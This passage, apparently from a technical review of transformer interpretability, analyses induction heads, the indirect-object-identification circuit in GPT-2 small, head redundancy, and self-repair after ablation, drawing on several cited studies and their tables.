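| | 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B (256) | 0 | 4.80 | 96 |
| | 4 | 0 | 0 |

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* concludes that OLMo 1B relies on two sharply specialised heads for induction, while Pythia 1B spreads it over six or more. In Pythia 1B, removing three heads eliminates 94% of correct answers, removing six eliminates 99%, and removing eleven eliminates all of them.

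These differences are less reliable than the percentages suggest because the intact models scored so low. The intact OLMo 1B solved only 20 of the 2,000 sequences. In Pythia 1B, the difference between removing three heads and removing eleven is only five sequences. The models probably score so low because the pair occurs only once among random tokens, with no other sign that the text will repeat.

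When accuracy is near zero, ablation can also make heads whose effects add look indispensable, because a small reduction in B's logit may be enough for another token to overtake it. The remaining heads may still raise B's logit substantially even when accuracy has fallen to zero.

A 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's architecture started from a higher accuracy, 16.1%. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, so these heads were not redundant on this measure. Three previous-token heads were also candidates, but removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at most one point. Removing all six heads lowered it to 0.85%.

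### The selectivity threshold

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* calls the quantity behind its selection "selectivity". It is the attention that a head gives to B, divided by the attention that each position would receive if the head spread its attention evenly:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to B}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of target positions, which is 1 in this test. The default threshold of 50 comes from Pythia 410M, where removing every head above it reduced accuracy to zero. The three heads in Pythia 1B and the four in OLMoE are the heads above 50. The larger sets in Pythia 1B come from lowering the threshold to 30 and then to 10. The two OLMo heads are the only ones above 100.

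By this formula, a selectivity of 50 in a 256-token sequence corresponds to about a fifth of a head's attention, and no head could exceed 255. But the reported induction values go up to 681, so the actual calculation must have used a smaller denominator, perhaps the attention that the head gives to unrelated positions. With a smaller denominator, a head that directs most of its attention to the first token could pass the threshold while giving B much less than a fifth of its attention. Such heads make up 54% of all heads in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo 1B.

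Some of the selected heads have two strong attention patterns. One head in Pythia 410M attends mainly to the first token but also has an induction selectivity of 124. Removing only this head, out of the eleven in the set, halved the model's accuracy on the test. We therefore can't infer much from the size of a set about how evenly its heads contribute.

### What random removals reveal

As a control, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* removes the same number of random heads from the same layers. For the sets of heads with selectivity above 50, this left accuracy almost unchanged in Pythia 1B, at 4.40%, and raised it to 2.20% in OLMo 1B, so the chosen heads matter more than their neighbours in these models. But in OLMoE, removing random heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%, nearly three quarters of the drop from removing the chosen heads. The paper attributes this to other heads in those layers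 that also contribute to induction.

In the controls for the eleven-head set in Pythia 1B, removing one random set of heads raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Removing eight other random sets gave an average accuracy of 8.02%, with a range of 0.65% to 28.30%. Follow-up experiments produced no consistent explanation.

These results suggest that Pythia 1B can do much more induction than its score of 4.05% implies, and that other heads normally suppress it. If so, the number of heads that must be ablated before accuracy reaches zero depends partly on how strong that suppression is. Testing each induction head with the other induction heads ablated, or measuring logit differences for each subset, would better show how much each head contributes.

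Removing a group of heads also doesn't show which step they perform. In Pythia 1B, removing eight previous-token heads, none of them among the three induction heads, reduced accuracy to zero as well. Induction needs both steps, so disabling either one produces the same score.

### Different counts from different training runs

The number and location of the heads can vary between training runs of the same model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on a related task, retrieving a code word from earlier in the text, and found four to six candidate heads, depending on the run.

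In one run, all four heads were in the first layer, and removing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered accuracy only from 0.995 to 0.941. In another run, removing four heads in the last two layers lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273, and removing four first-layer heads lowered it to 0.251. The second model used more heads for retrieval and did better on examples unlike those in training.

Further training seems to matter less once a set of heads has formed. The 124-million-parameter model had five heads above the threshold at the end of its original training, and the same five were still above it after more training on a different collection of text. Both collections were English web text, so a larger change in the data might have had more effect.

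### Few-shot tasks

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested how much two larger models depend on induction heads in few-shot tasks, where the prompt gives several examples with their answers before a new case. They scored every head by its attention to the expected token in repeated random sequences, then mean-ablated the top 1% and the top 3%. These were about 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, and about 23 and 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

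In the repetition task, the model had to recognise letter sequences of the form X H X H. In the word-pair task, it had to distinguish pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (a piece of furniture and a profession). The two labels were the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", so guessing gives 50%. The table shows percentage accuracy with ten examples.

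| Task and model | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 1% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Llama | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 85.9 | 79.7 |
| Repetition, InternLM | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 86.9 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, Llama | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, InternLM | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 94.6 | 96.3 |

About ten heads account for most of Llama's ability on the repetition task. The same ten seem almost unnecessary on word pairs, but the intact model scores 99.4% there, so a ceiling effect may hide their contribution. With only five examples, the intact model scores 83.1%, and removing the ten heads lowers that score by 11 points.

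In InternLM, by contrast, removing the first 23 heads lowered performance on the repetition task by nearly 15 points, but removing 46 more lowered it by less than one point, leaving the model more than 20 points above chance. Either induction heads with lower scores can sustain the behaviour, or the model also uses another mechanism.

Crosbie and Shutova found similar effects on ordinary language tasks, where they measured how much ten examples improved the model's accuracy. When the task was to separate subjective from objective sentences, removing the top 1% of heads in Llama reduced this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. When the task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the reduction was 113%, so the model did worse with examples than it had without them. In hate speech detection, however, removing the induction heads had no more effect than removing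 random heads.

Crosbie and Shutova also tested leaving the heads active but blocking their attention to the tokens that induction would select. In Llama, this usually did somewhat less harm than removing the heads, but in InternLM it did more. Accuracy on the repetition task in InternLM was 61.2% with the top 3% of heads blocked and 72.5% with them removed. They conclude that the heads depend heavily on this attention pattern. Some of the extra damage in InternLM may be spoofing, because a blocked head has to attend to other tokens and passes on the wrong information, while a mean-ablated head writes only its average output.

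Other kinds of heads may contribute to few-shot tasks. A function-vector head, for example, writes a signal that represents the task, such as "give the opposite of this word", instead of copying a token. If some of the heads with high induction scores also do this, removing them disrupts both functions. To separate the two, researchers would have to remove only the induction heads that are not function-vector heads, then only the function-vector heads that are not induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that ablating one group of heads cannot show that those heads are the only mechanism.

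### Why a high induction score is not proof

Crosbie and Shutova call their heads "behavioural" induction heads because the score measures only where a head attends, not whether it copies what it finds. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found heads that attended to the expected token but lowered its logit. These heads would rank high on an attention score even though they work against induction.

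A head that attends to the right token and copies it may not rely on a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves that occurrence's position. The later head shifts this position forward by one and attends to the token there. Both mechanisms produce the same attention pattern on repeated text, but they depend on different earlier heads.

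A head's behaviour on random tokens also doesn't fully show what it does on real text. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 on random sequences. When given a sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in the earlier language that corresponded to the next word of the translation. Its copying score was only 0.20, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

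A low induction strength can also be misleading. Singh and colleagues forced a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label throughout training, which gave it the lowest possible induction strength. The network still learned the task by copying both labels from the prompt and using this head to subtract the wrong one.

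## How the IOI circuit divides its work among 26 heads

The IOI circuit of GPT-2 small has more steps than induction and uses induction heads in an unusual role. Wang and colleagues sorted its heads into seven classes, which mostly work in sequence, while the heads within each class work in parallel. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, the middle heads carry this information to the final "to", and the late heads copy "Mary" instead of "John".

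| Class | Heads (layer.head) | Position where they act | Where they attend | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | mark "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signal the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | signal the repetition and its position |
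| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | copy names, mainly when the name movers are missing |

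These add up to 26 heads, although Wang and colleagues give 28 in the abstract on the conference's website. The circuit also relies on the MLPs, which stay active in all the tests of it. Removing any single MLP except the first does little harm, but removing every MLP after the first lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1.

### Detecting the repeated name

Information about the first "John" reaches the second "John" by two routes. The duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second to the first. To test this behavior outside IOI, Wang and colleagues used sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 ranked among the top three in the model for attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Head 0.10 did not stand out on this test. On web text it attends mostly to the current token, but when that token is a name that has occurred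 before, it attends to the earlier occurrence.

The other route is the usual two-step induction mechanism, in which heads 2.2 and 4.11 mark "went" as the word after "John" and the induction heads attend to it from the second "John". Path patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" identified 2.2 and 4.11, and on random sequences these heads attend to the previous token more than any other heads do. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 have two of the model's five highest induction scores, and both raise the logit of the expected next token. The evidence that 5.8 and 5.9 are induction heads is weaker, because 5.8 gives "went" less than a tenth of its attention and 5.9 also attends to words before the first "John".

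The rest of the IOI circuit uses the position of the first "John" to find "Mary". Ordinary induction would only predict "went" after the second "John", which doesn't help. The duplicate-token and induction heads pass on this position and very little about which name is there. Wang and colleagues showed this by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on other sentences. When the repeated name was in a different position in those sentences, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads. When a different name was repeated in the same position, it fell less than 8% as much.

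How an induction head turns its match into a position signal remains unexplained. Wang and colleagues did not analyse the weights of these heads or the duplicate-token heads in detail, and they list both checks as missing.

### The position signal and the token signal

The S-inhibition heads act at the final "to", where they give the second "John" an average attention weight of 0.51. They write two signals that affect the name movers' queries. The position signal steers the name movers away from the position of the first "John", whatever name is there, while the token signal steers them away from the name "John" at any position.

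To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with those heads' outputs on sentences where one or both signals differed. The table gives an example of each kind of sentence for an original in which Mary comes first and John is repeated.

| Names in the sentence that supplied the outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference | Fitted value |
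|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna, Paul, Paul | original | unrelated | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John, Mary, Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John, Mary, John | inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Paul, Anna, Paul | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary, John, Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The fitted values come from a simple sum:

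$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the inverted one. Wang and colleagues report an average error of 7% of the original logit difference, so the two signals are close to additive. Position accounts for about 70% of the fitted total.

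The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two mentions of John, because replacing the outputs with those from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance left the logit difference at 3.57. The token signal probably comes directly from the second "John", since the S-inhibition heads attend there and the earlier classes of heads pass on so little information about the name.

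The experiment replaced the outputs of all four heads together, so it doesn't show whether each head carries both signals or some heads specialise in one. The two signals could be additive in either case.

### Copying the answer

Wang and colleagues found that the attention weight on the right name averaged 0.59 across the three name movers and all the sentences. The more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To test the heads' OV circuits separately from their attention, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each name mover, and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

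This last test shows that a name mover would copy "John" as readily as "Mary" if it attended to "John". The choice between the names must therefore come from the attention pattern, which the S-inhibition heads change.

The two negative name movers also attend to the right name but lower its logit. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, they pass the copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident in its prediction, which would limit the loss when the prediction is wrong.

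The backup name movers are the most loosely defined class. Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers and looked for heads outside the other classes whose direct effect on the logit difference then exceeded 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight heads they found resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. The total of 26 therefore depends partly on the threshold, though the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

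### How evenly the heads in a class share a step

Wang and colleagues published a table of logit differences to show that every head in the circuit matters. For several classes of heads, the table shows the effect of keeping only one head from the class. With all four S-inhibition heads removed from the circuit, the logit difference is 0.24. Restoring only head 8.10 raises it to 1.01, while restoring only 7.9 raises it to 0.92, only 8.6 to 0.86, and only 7.3 to 0.43. These individual gains of 0.77, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.19 add up to 2.26.

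Comparing this sum with the gain from restoring all four heads requires the whole circuit's score, but the study's text and table lead to different values. The text puts the circuit 0.46 below the model, which implies a score of 3.10. In the table, the row that removes only head 9.9 from the complete circuit has a score of 2.62 before the removal. The better baseline is 2.62 because the other scores come from the same table. The next table shows the results for both baselines.

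| Class | Score with the class removed | Sum of separate gains | Gain from the whole class (baseline 2.62) | Gain from the whole class (baseline 3.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | 0.24 | 2.26 | 2.38 | 2.86 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.60 | 2.81 | 2.02 | 2.50 |
| Induction | 0.97 | 1.64 (5.5 and 6.9 only) | 1.65 | 2.13 |
| Previous-token | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.79 |

The S-inhibition heads share their work almost additively. Their combined gain is slightly larger than the sum of their separate gains, so there is no sign that one can replace another.

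The duplicate-token heads are partly redundant under either baseline. Restoring head 0.1 alone gives 1.90, head 0.10 gives 1.66 and head 3.0 gives 1.05, and the sum of these gains exceeds the gain from restoring the whole class. The evidence for the previous-token heads is inconclusive. Restoring head 4.11 alone gives 2.28 and head 2.2 alone gives 1.75, which suggests slight redundancy under the lower baseline, while the higher baseline suggests that each head works better with the other.

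The table has keep-one scores for only two of the four induction heads, 5.5 (2.12) and 6.9 (1.46). Wang and colleagues tested the other two by removing each from a circuit that already lacked the negative name movers. Removing 5.9 lowered the logit difference from 4.07 to 3.33, and removing 5.8 lowered it to 3.83, so both contribute. But if the lower baseline is used, heads 5.5 and 6.9 already account for the whole class's gain. This suggests that the heads are partly redundant, though the two pairs were tested in different conditions.

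The classes also differ in how much they depend on their strongest head. Head 8.10 accounts for about a third of the combined effect of the S-inhibition heads. Heads 0.1, 5.5 and 4.11 each account for between half and three quarters of their class's combined effect, depending on the baseline. S-inhibition is therefore the most evenly shared step, with three heads of similar strength and a weaker fourth.

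For the name movers, the table shows successive removals instead. Removing 9.9 lowers the score from 2.62 to 2.26, and removing 10.0 as well lowers it to 1.91. Removing 9.6 after that raises it to 2.11. Head 9.6 still passes the minimality test because the test considers only the size of the change, not its direction. Removing six of the backup heads one after another then lowers the score to 0.81. The other two backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, each change the score by only 0.04, just over 1% of the model's logit difference.

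These figures come from the circuit with all other heads ablated. In the full model, those heads may make up for some of the losses.

### Two routes that both seem necessary

Wang and colleagues describe the induction heads as performing the same role as the duplicate-token heads, but neither class is enough on its own. Removing the duplicate-token heads lowers the circuit's score of 2.62 by 2.02, and removing the induction heads lowers it by 1.65. The two losses add up to 3.67, more than the circuit's entire score.

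The table has no score for the circuit with both classes removed. If their effects were additive, that score would be −1.05, meaning the circuit would prefer "John", and redundancy would lower it further. That is unlikely, because removing both classes would remove the position signal but leave the token signal, which favours "Mary". The two classes are therefore probably needed together, even though they supply the same kind of information.

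One possible explanation is that the duplicate-token heads feed the induction heads, since they sit in earlier layers and act at the same position. Such a connection would appear in the induction heads' queries at the second "John", but Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect those queries and found no significant effect. Another possibility is that the attention softmax responds weakly to a position signal of half the usual strength. One could test this by removing the two classes of heads separately and together, and measuring the name movers' attention each time.

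### Faithfulness and completeness

Wang and colleagues report that the 26-head circuit achieves 87% of the model's logit difference, though the table's 2.62 would make this 74%. They compared it with a smaller circuit of 13 heads, containing the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and two heads each from the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token classes. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within about 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. One likely reason is that the smaller circuit leaves out the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference.

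Completeness tests distinguished the two circuits more clearly. When Wang and colleagues removed whole classes or random sets of heads from both the model and the smaller circuit, the model often did much better than the smaller circuit. The full circuit stayed close to the model. But both circuits failed when a greedy search chose which heads to remove. The gap between the full circuit and the model then reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

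The sets the search found mixed heads from different classes. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and another combined both negative name movers with heads from five other classes. Wang and colleagues could not interpret these sets. The gaps suggest that the model can compensate for losing such mixed sets in ways the circuit can't, but they don't show which heads are responsible.

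The 87% also depends on the ablation method. Variengien, a co-author of the IOI study, later examined the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the replacement should not matter. The circuit did less well. He attributes the difference partly to resampling, which was more destructive here than mean ablation, and partly to the fact that causal scrubbing tests individual paths. In the original faithfulness test, the name movers still receive the correct output of the induction heads through every route, including routes that the explanation doesn't mention. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders as a further warning that circuit scores are fragile.

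### Three heads in one model, two in another

He et al. counted how many heads are enough to change the model's answer. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in which name is repeated ("John gave" or "Mary gave", for example). They ran the model on one sentence, replaced the outputs of some heads at the final position with their outputs on the other sentence, and checked whether the model now ranked the other name higher. A set of heads counted as sufficient if the ranking flipped on more than 90% of 2,048 pairs.

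In GPT-2 small, no single head and no pair among all 144 heads was sufficient, but a set of three was.

Heads whose effects simply add up can still produce a minimum of three heads, so that minimum doesn't establish joint need. When Wang and colleagues inverted both signals in all four S-inhibition heads, the average logit difference moved from 3.55 to −3.16. If the heads divide this change in proportion to their keep-one gains, inverting the signals in the strongest head would bring the average to about 1.3, in the strongest two to about −0.8, and in the strongest three to about −2.6. One head would then rarely change the answer, two would do so often but not reliably, and three would do so nearly always. A threshold of 90% could therefore require three heads.

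They also tested five models with the same architecture as GPT-2 small, all trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. In each, exactly one pair of heads out of 10,296 was sufficient, although all six models solved the task with 98.9% to 99.8% accuracy. With the threshold at 95%, the five models needed two or three heads. In one, the number changed from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy barely changed. Such a count therefore depends on the training run and the threshold as well as the task.

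Small samples add to the uncertainty. He and colleagues simulated the usual practice of estimating each set's success rate on a batch of prompts and comparing the best rate with the threshold. When the best set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice wrongly classified some set as sufficient 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

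### The circuit in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path patching analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has more layers and heads. They found the same main stages: heads that detect the repeated name, heads that inhibit attention to it, and heads that copy the remaining name. Wang and colleagues had done a preliminary search of the same model and also found that only a few heads affect the output directly, though not all of these heads attended to the two names.

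The circuits in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium differ most in their negative name movers. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to the correct name and lower its logit. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found one active negative head, 19.1, which attends only to the second mention of the subject. It helps the model by lowering the logit of that repeated name, and it has the largest direct effect on the logit difference of any head. Two heads with the same kind of OV circuit can therefore have opposite effects on the task because they attend to different words.

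Merullo and colleagues then asked whether the model uses these heads for anything else. The prompt in their second task gives one worked example and then lists three coloured objects, and the model must give the colour of one. They took the most important 2% of heads at each stage for each task and found that 25 of 32, or 78%, were shared, though they note that there is no exact way to measure this overlap. The tasks shared most of their copying heads, but the order of importance differed. Head 18.5 mattered much more for IOI, while head 15.14 was the most important for colours.

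The two tasks differed mainly in how other heads steered the copying heads. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads directed them towards the right object instead of away from a wrong one. The inhibition heads were also active, but they spread their signal over all the colours and slightly harmed performance. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to act more as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is good evidence that inhibition and copying form a mechanism that works outside IOI sentences. It also means that a head's share of the copying depends on the task, so it can't be inferred from IOI alone.

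### Sentences in which both names occur twice

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit's algorithm discards every repeated name, which leaves none to output if both names occur twice. They built prompts like this by inserting a neutral sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", after the part that introduces John and Mary and before the part in which John gives something away.

The extra "Mary" lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23 and raised the share of sentences in which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra "John" in the same place had no such effect, so the added sentence alone did not cause the change. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting duplicates. But the algorithm would have discarded both names, and the model still preferred "Mary", the right one, in more than three quarters of the sentences. Wang and colleagues note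 that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John" in these sentences, a pattern their account doesn't cover.

A forum post titled *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm* reports a much smaller effect. With an incidental second "Mary", accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%. The duplicate-token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as to a repeated subject, giving its earlier mention an average attention weight of 0.53 to 0.57. Most of the S-inhibition heads' attention stayed on the second "John", and the name movers still attended mainly to "Mary". If these results hold, the S-inhibition heads select which of the duplicates detected by earlier heads to act on. It is not known how they do this, and Wang and colleagues list these heads' attention patterns among the things they do not understand.

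### What fine-tuning changes

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data) and searched for the circuit again at several points. The existing heads performed their roles more strongly, and new heads joined the circuit, taking on roles it already contained.

| Epochs | Logit difference, model | Logit difference, new circuit | Difference between the new and the original circuit |
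|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The last column compares the new circuit with the original set of heads, both run in the fine-tuned model. Chhabra and colleagues interpret it as the total contribution of the added heads. By that measure, the original heads account for almost all the improvement after 100 epochs, even though the circuit had grown by about two fifths since the first epoch. But the small differences could also mean the added heads are redundant with the original ones.

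After three epochs of further training, backup head 10.10 behaved like a name mover in the intact model, and its direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers also became stronger, although they work against the task the model was training on. A head's class therefore describes what it does in a particular trained model, and it can change with a modest amount of further training.

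Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on sentences that ended with a random name. After three epochs, the name movers could no longer copy the right name. In one example, "Mary" was still the top prediction with a logit of 21.70, but four unrelated names had logits above 21. The damage came from changes to heads already in the circuit. A few epochs of training on correct sentences restored the original mechanism.

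### The circuit as an answer key

Other researchers now treat the IOI circuit as a known answer and test new methods against it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) bases its tests on the circuit's account, in which the position and name of the repeated subject have reached the final word by the end of layer 8. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the heads' published roles as settled before its own experiments began. The list of heads still varies between papers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* counts ten circuit heads in layer 8 and earlier, while the table of Wang and colleagues has 13.

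Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, question this use of published circuits. They built a system in which the language model Claude Opus 4.1 designs experiments to work out what each head in a circuit does, and compared its explanations with those from six earlier analyses. Their answer key for GPT-2 small had 18 heads in six classes, which matches the number of heads in the circuit without the backup heads.

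The published explanations can be wrong or incomplete. An earlier study of IOI in Pythia-160M labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. A system's correct answer may therefore be counted as an error if it differs from such a label.

A system can also match the published answer from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the classes of heads and the heads in each. It wrongly included two heads among the duplicate-token heads: 1.4, which is not in the circuit, and 2.2, which is a previous-token head. To test how much the system relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with random values. Its explanations became much worse once the noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't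 account for its performance. With less noise the explanations changed little, which could mean either that the system relied on memory or that it could still identify the pattern in the real results.

As an alternative to answer keys, Haklay and colleagues tested whether heads are interchangeable by swapping the QK weights of two heads, and separately their OV weights, and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If two heads perform the same operation, swapping their weights should change the predictions little. By this measure, the other name movers were closer to head 10.0 than heads from other classes were.

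They then scored whole groupings with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The published IOI classes scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groupings of similar sizes. This independently supports the idea that heads in a class do similar work, though a score of 0.21 means that heads in the same class still differ considerably. The best grouping from a simpler version of the automated system, which interpreted fixed experimental results in a single pass, also scored 0.21.

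## Heads that compensate when another is removed

Wang and colleagues found that removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small lowers the IOI logit difference by only 5%, because other heads then contribute more to the answer. This is an example of self-repair, in which ablating one component changes what later components do in the same forward pass, without retraining, and part of the behaviour survives.

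### Which heads make up the loss

Of the eight backup name movers, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave most like name movers, while 9.7, 10.2, 11.2 and 11.9 are less obvious substitutes.

The removal also made both negative name movers push less strongly against the right answer, and head 10.7 began to push towards it. Some S-inhibition heads also gained a positive direct effect, but Wang and colleagues didn't count them as backups because these heads already had a role in the circuit.

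Gong and colleagues repeated the removal in 2026 and added up what each group of heads contributes directly to the logit difference.

| Component | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers contributed 2.52 directly, but removing them lowered the model's total by only 0.28. Slightly more than half of the compensation came from outside the backup class. The other 133 heads include the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit. If they stop doing so, this helps as much as other heads starting to raise it.

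A loss of 0.28 is 11% of the intact logit difference, about twice the percentage Wang and colleagues reported. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and a single sentence template, always with the right name first. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and 15 templates with both name orders, and their intact logit difference was 3.56. Any of these differences could explain the larger loss, but neither study tests which one does. In a separate experiment, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers gradually, and complete removal lowered the logit difference by 9%, from 2.58 to 2.36.

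### Proposed mechanisms

Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation in GPT-2 came from dropout, a technique that randomly sets some activations to zero during training and so trains a model to cope with missing parts. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a later layer compensated. They named this the Hydra effect. Their model had trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation, although it could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2. Training the same model with and without dropout would show how much it contributes.

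Heads may also be redundant on one task because they do different work on others. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but consider redundancy more likely on a narrow slice of the training data such as IOI. They also found that most of the name movers and backup heads raise the expected next token's logit on repeated random sequences, so the backup heads do work even when no name mover has been removed.

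Copy suppression is the best-understood mechanism. McDougall and colleagues showed that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is predicting, if that token has already appeared in the text. Suppose the name movers add 3 points to the logit of "Mary", and a suppressing head subtracts 0.4 points for each point added. Removing the name movers eliminates both their 3 points and the 1.2 points of suppression, so the logit falls by only 1.8. The drop in suppression offsets 40% of the lost contribution, although the suppressing head followed the same rule throughout. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of self-repair on IOI in GPT-2 small to the two negative heads.

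Copy suppression doesn't immediately explain why head 10.7 favoured the right answer, since a head with nothing to suppress should contribute nothing. Perhaps the remaining signal at that point in the model favours "John", and the head suppresses "John" instead. Wang and colleagues left the mechanism unexplained.

Layer normalisation is another source of recovery, because when an ablation shrinks the final residual stream, normalisation scales up what remains. Gong and colleagues tested this by rerunning their ablations with the intact model's normalisation scale. The backup heads kept 81% of the growth in their ablation effects, so rescaling accounted for about a fifth. On a different task, in which models judge whether statements are true, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that rescaling accounted for no more than 4.5% of the change in the components it checked.

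Finally, some MLP neurons erase part of an earlier head's output, and erase less when that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda described this effect in a 2024 study of self-repair on ordinary text, and called it anti-erasure. They also attributed part of the recovery to layer normalisation, and concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

In IOI, MLPs seem to add little to the recovery directly. In Gong and colleagues' figures, subtracting the heads' contributions from the model's total logit difference leaves 0.26 before the removal and 0.22 after it. This remainder comes from the MLPs and everything else that isn't an attention head. Individual neurons could still have changed in opposite directions.

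### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by looking for direct effects on the two names. Gong and colleagues wanted a method that works without knowing which output to look for. Their conditional co-ablation (CoAx) starts from a set of primary heads, here the three name movers. It ablates every other head twice, once with the primary heads present and once with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows:

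$$\text{CoAx}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_{P} - z_{P \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $u$ is the candidate head, $P$ is the set of primary heads, and $z_A$ is the model's logits when the heads in $A$ are ablated. The first term is the candidate's effect with the primary heads ablated, and the second is its effect in the intact model. A head that has the same effect in both conditions scores zero.

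The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big]$$

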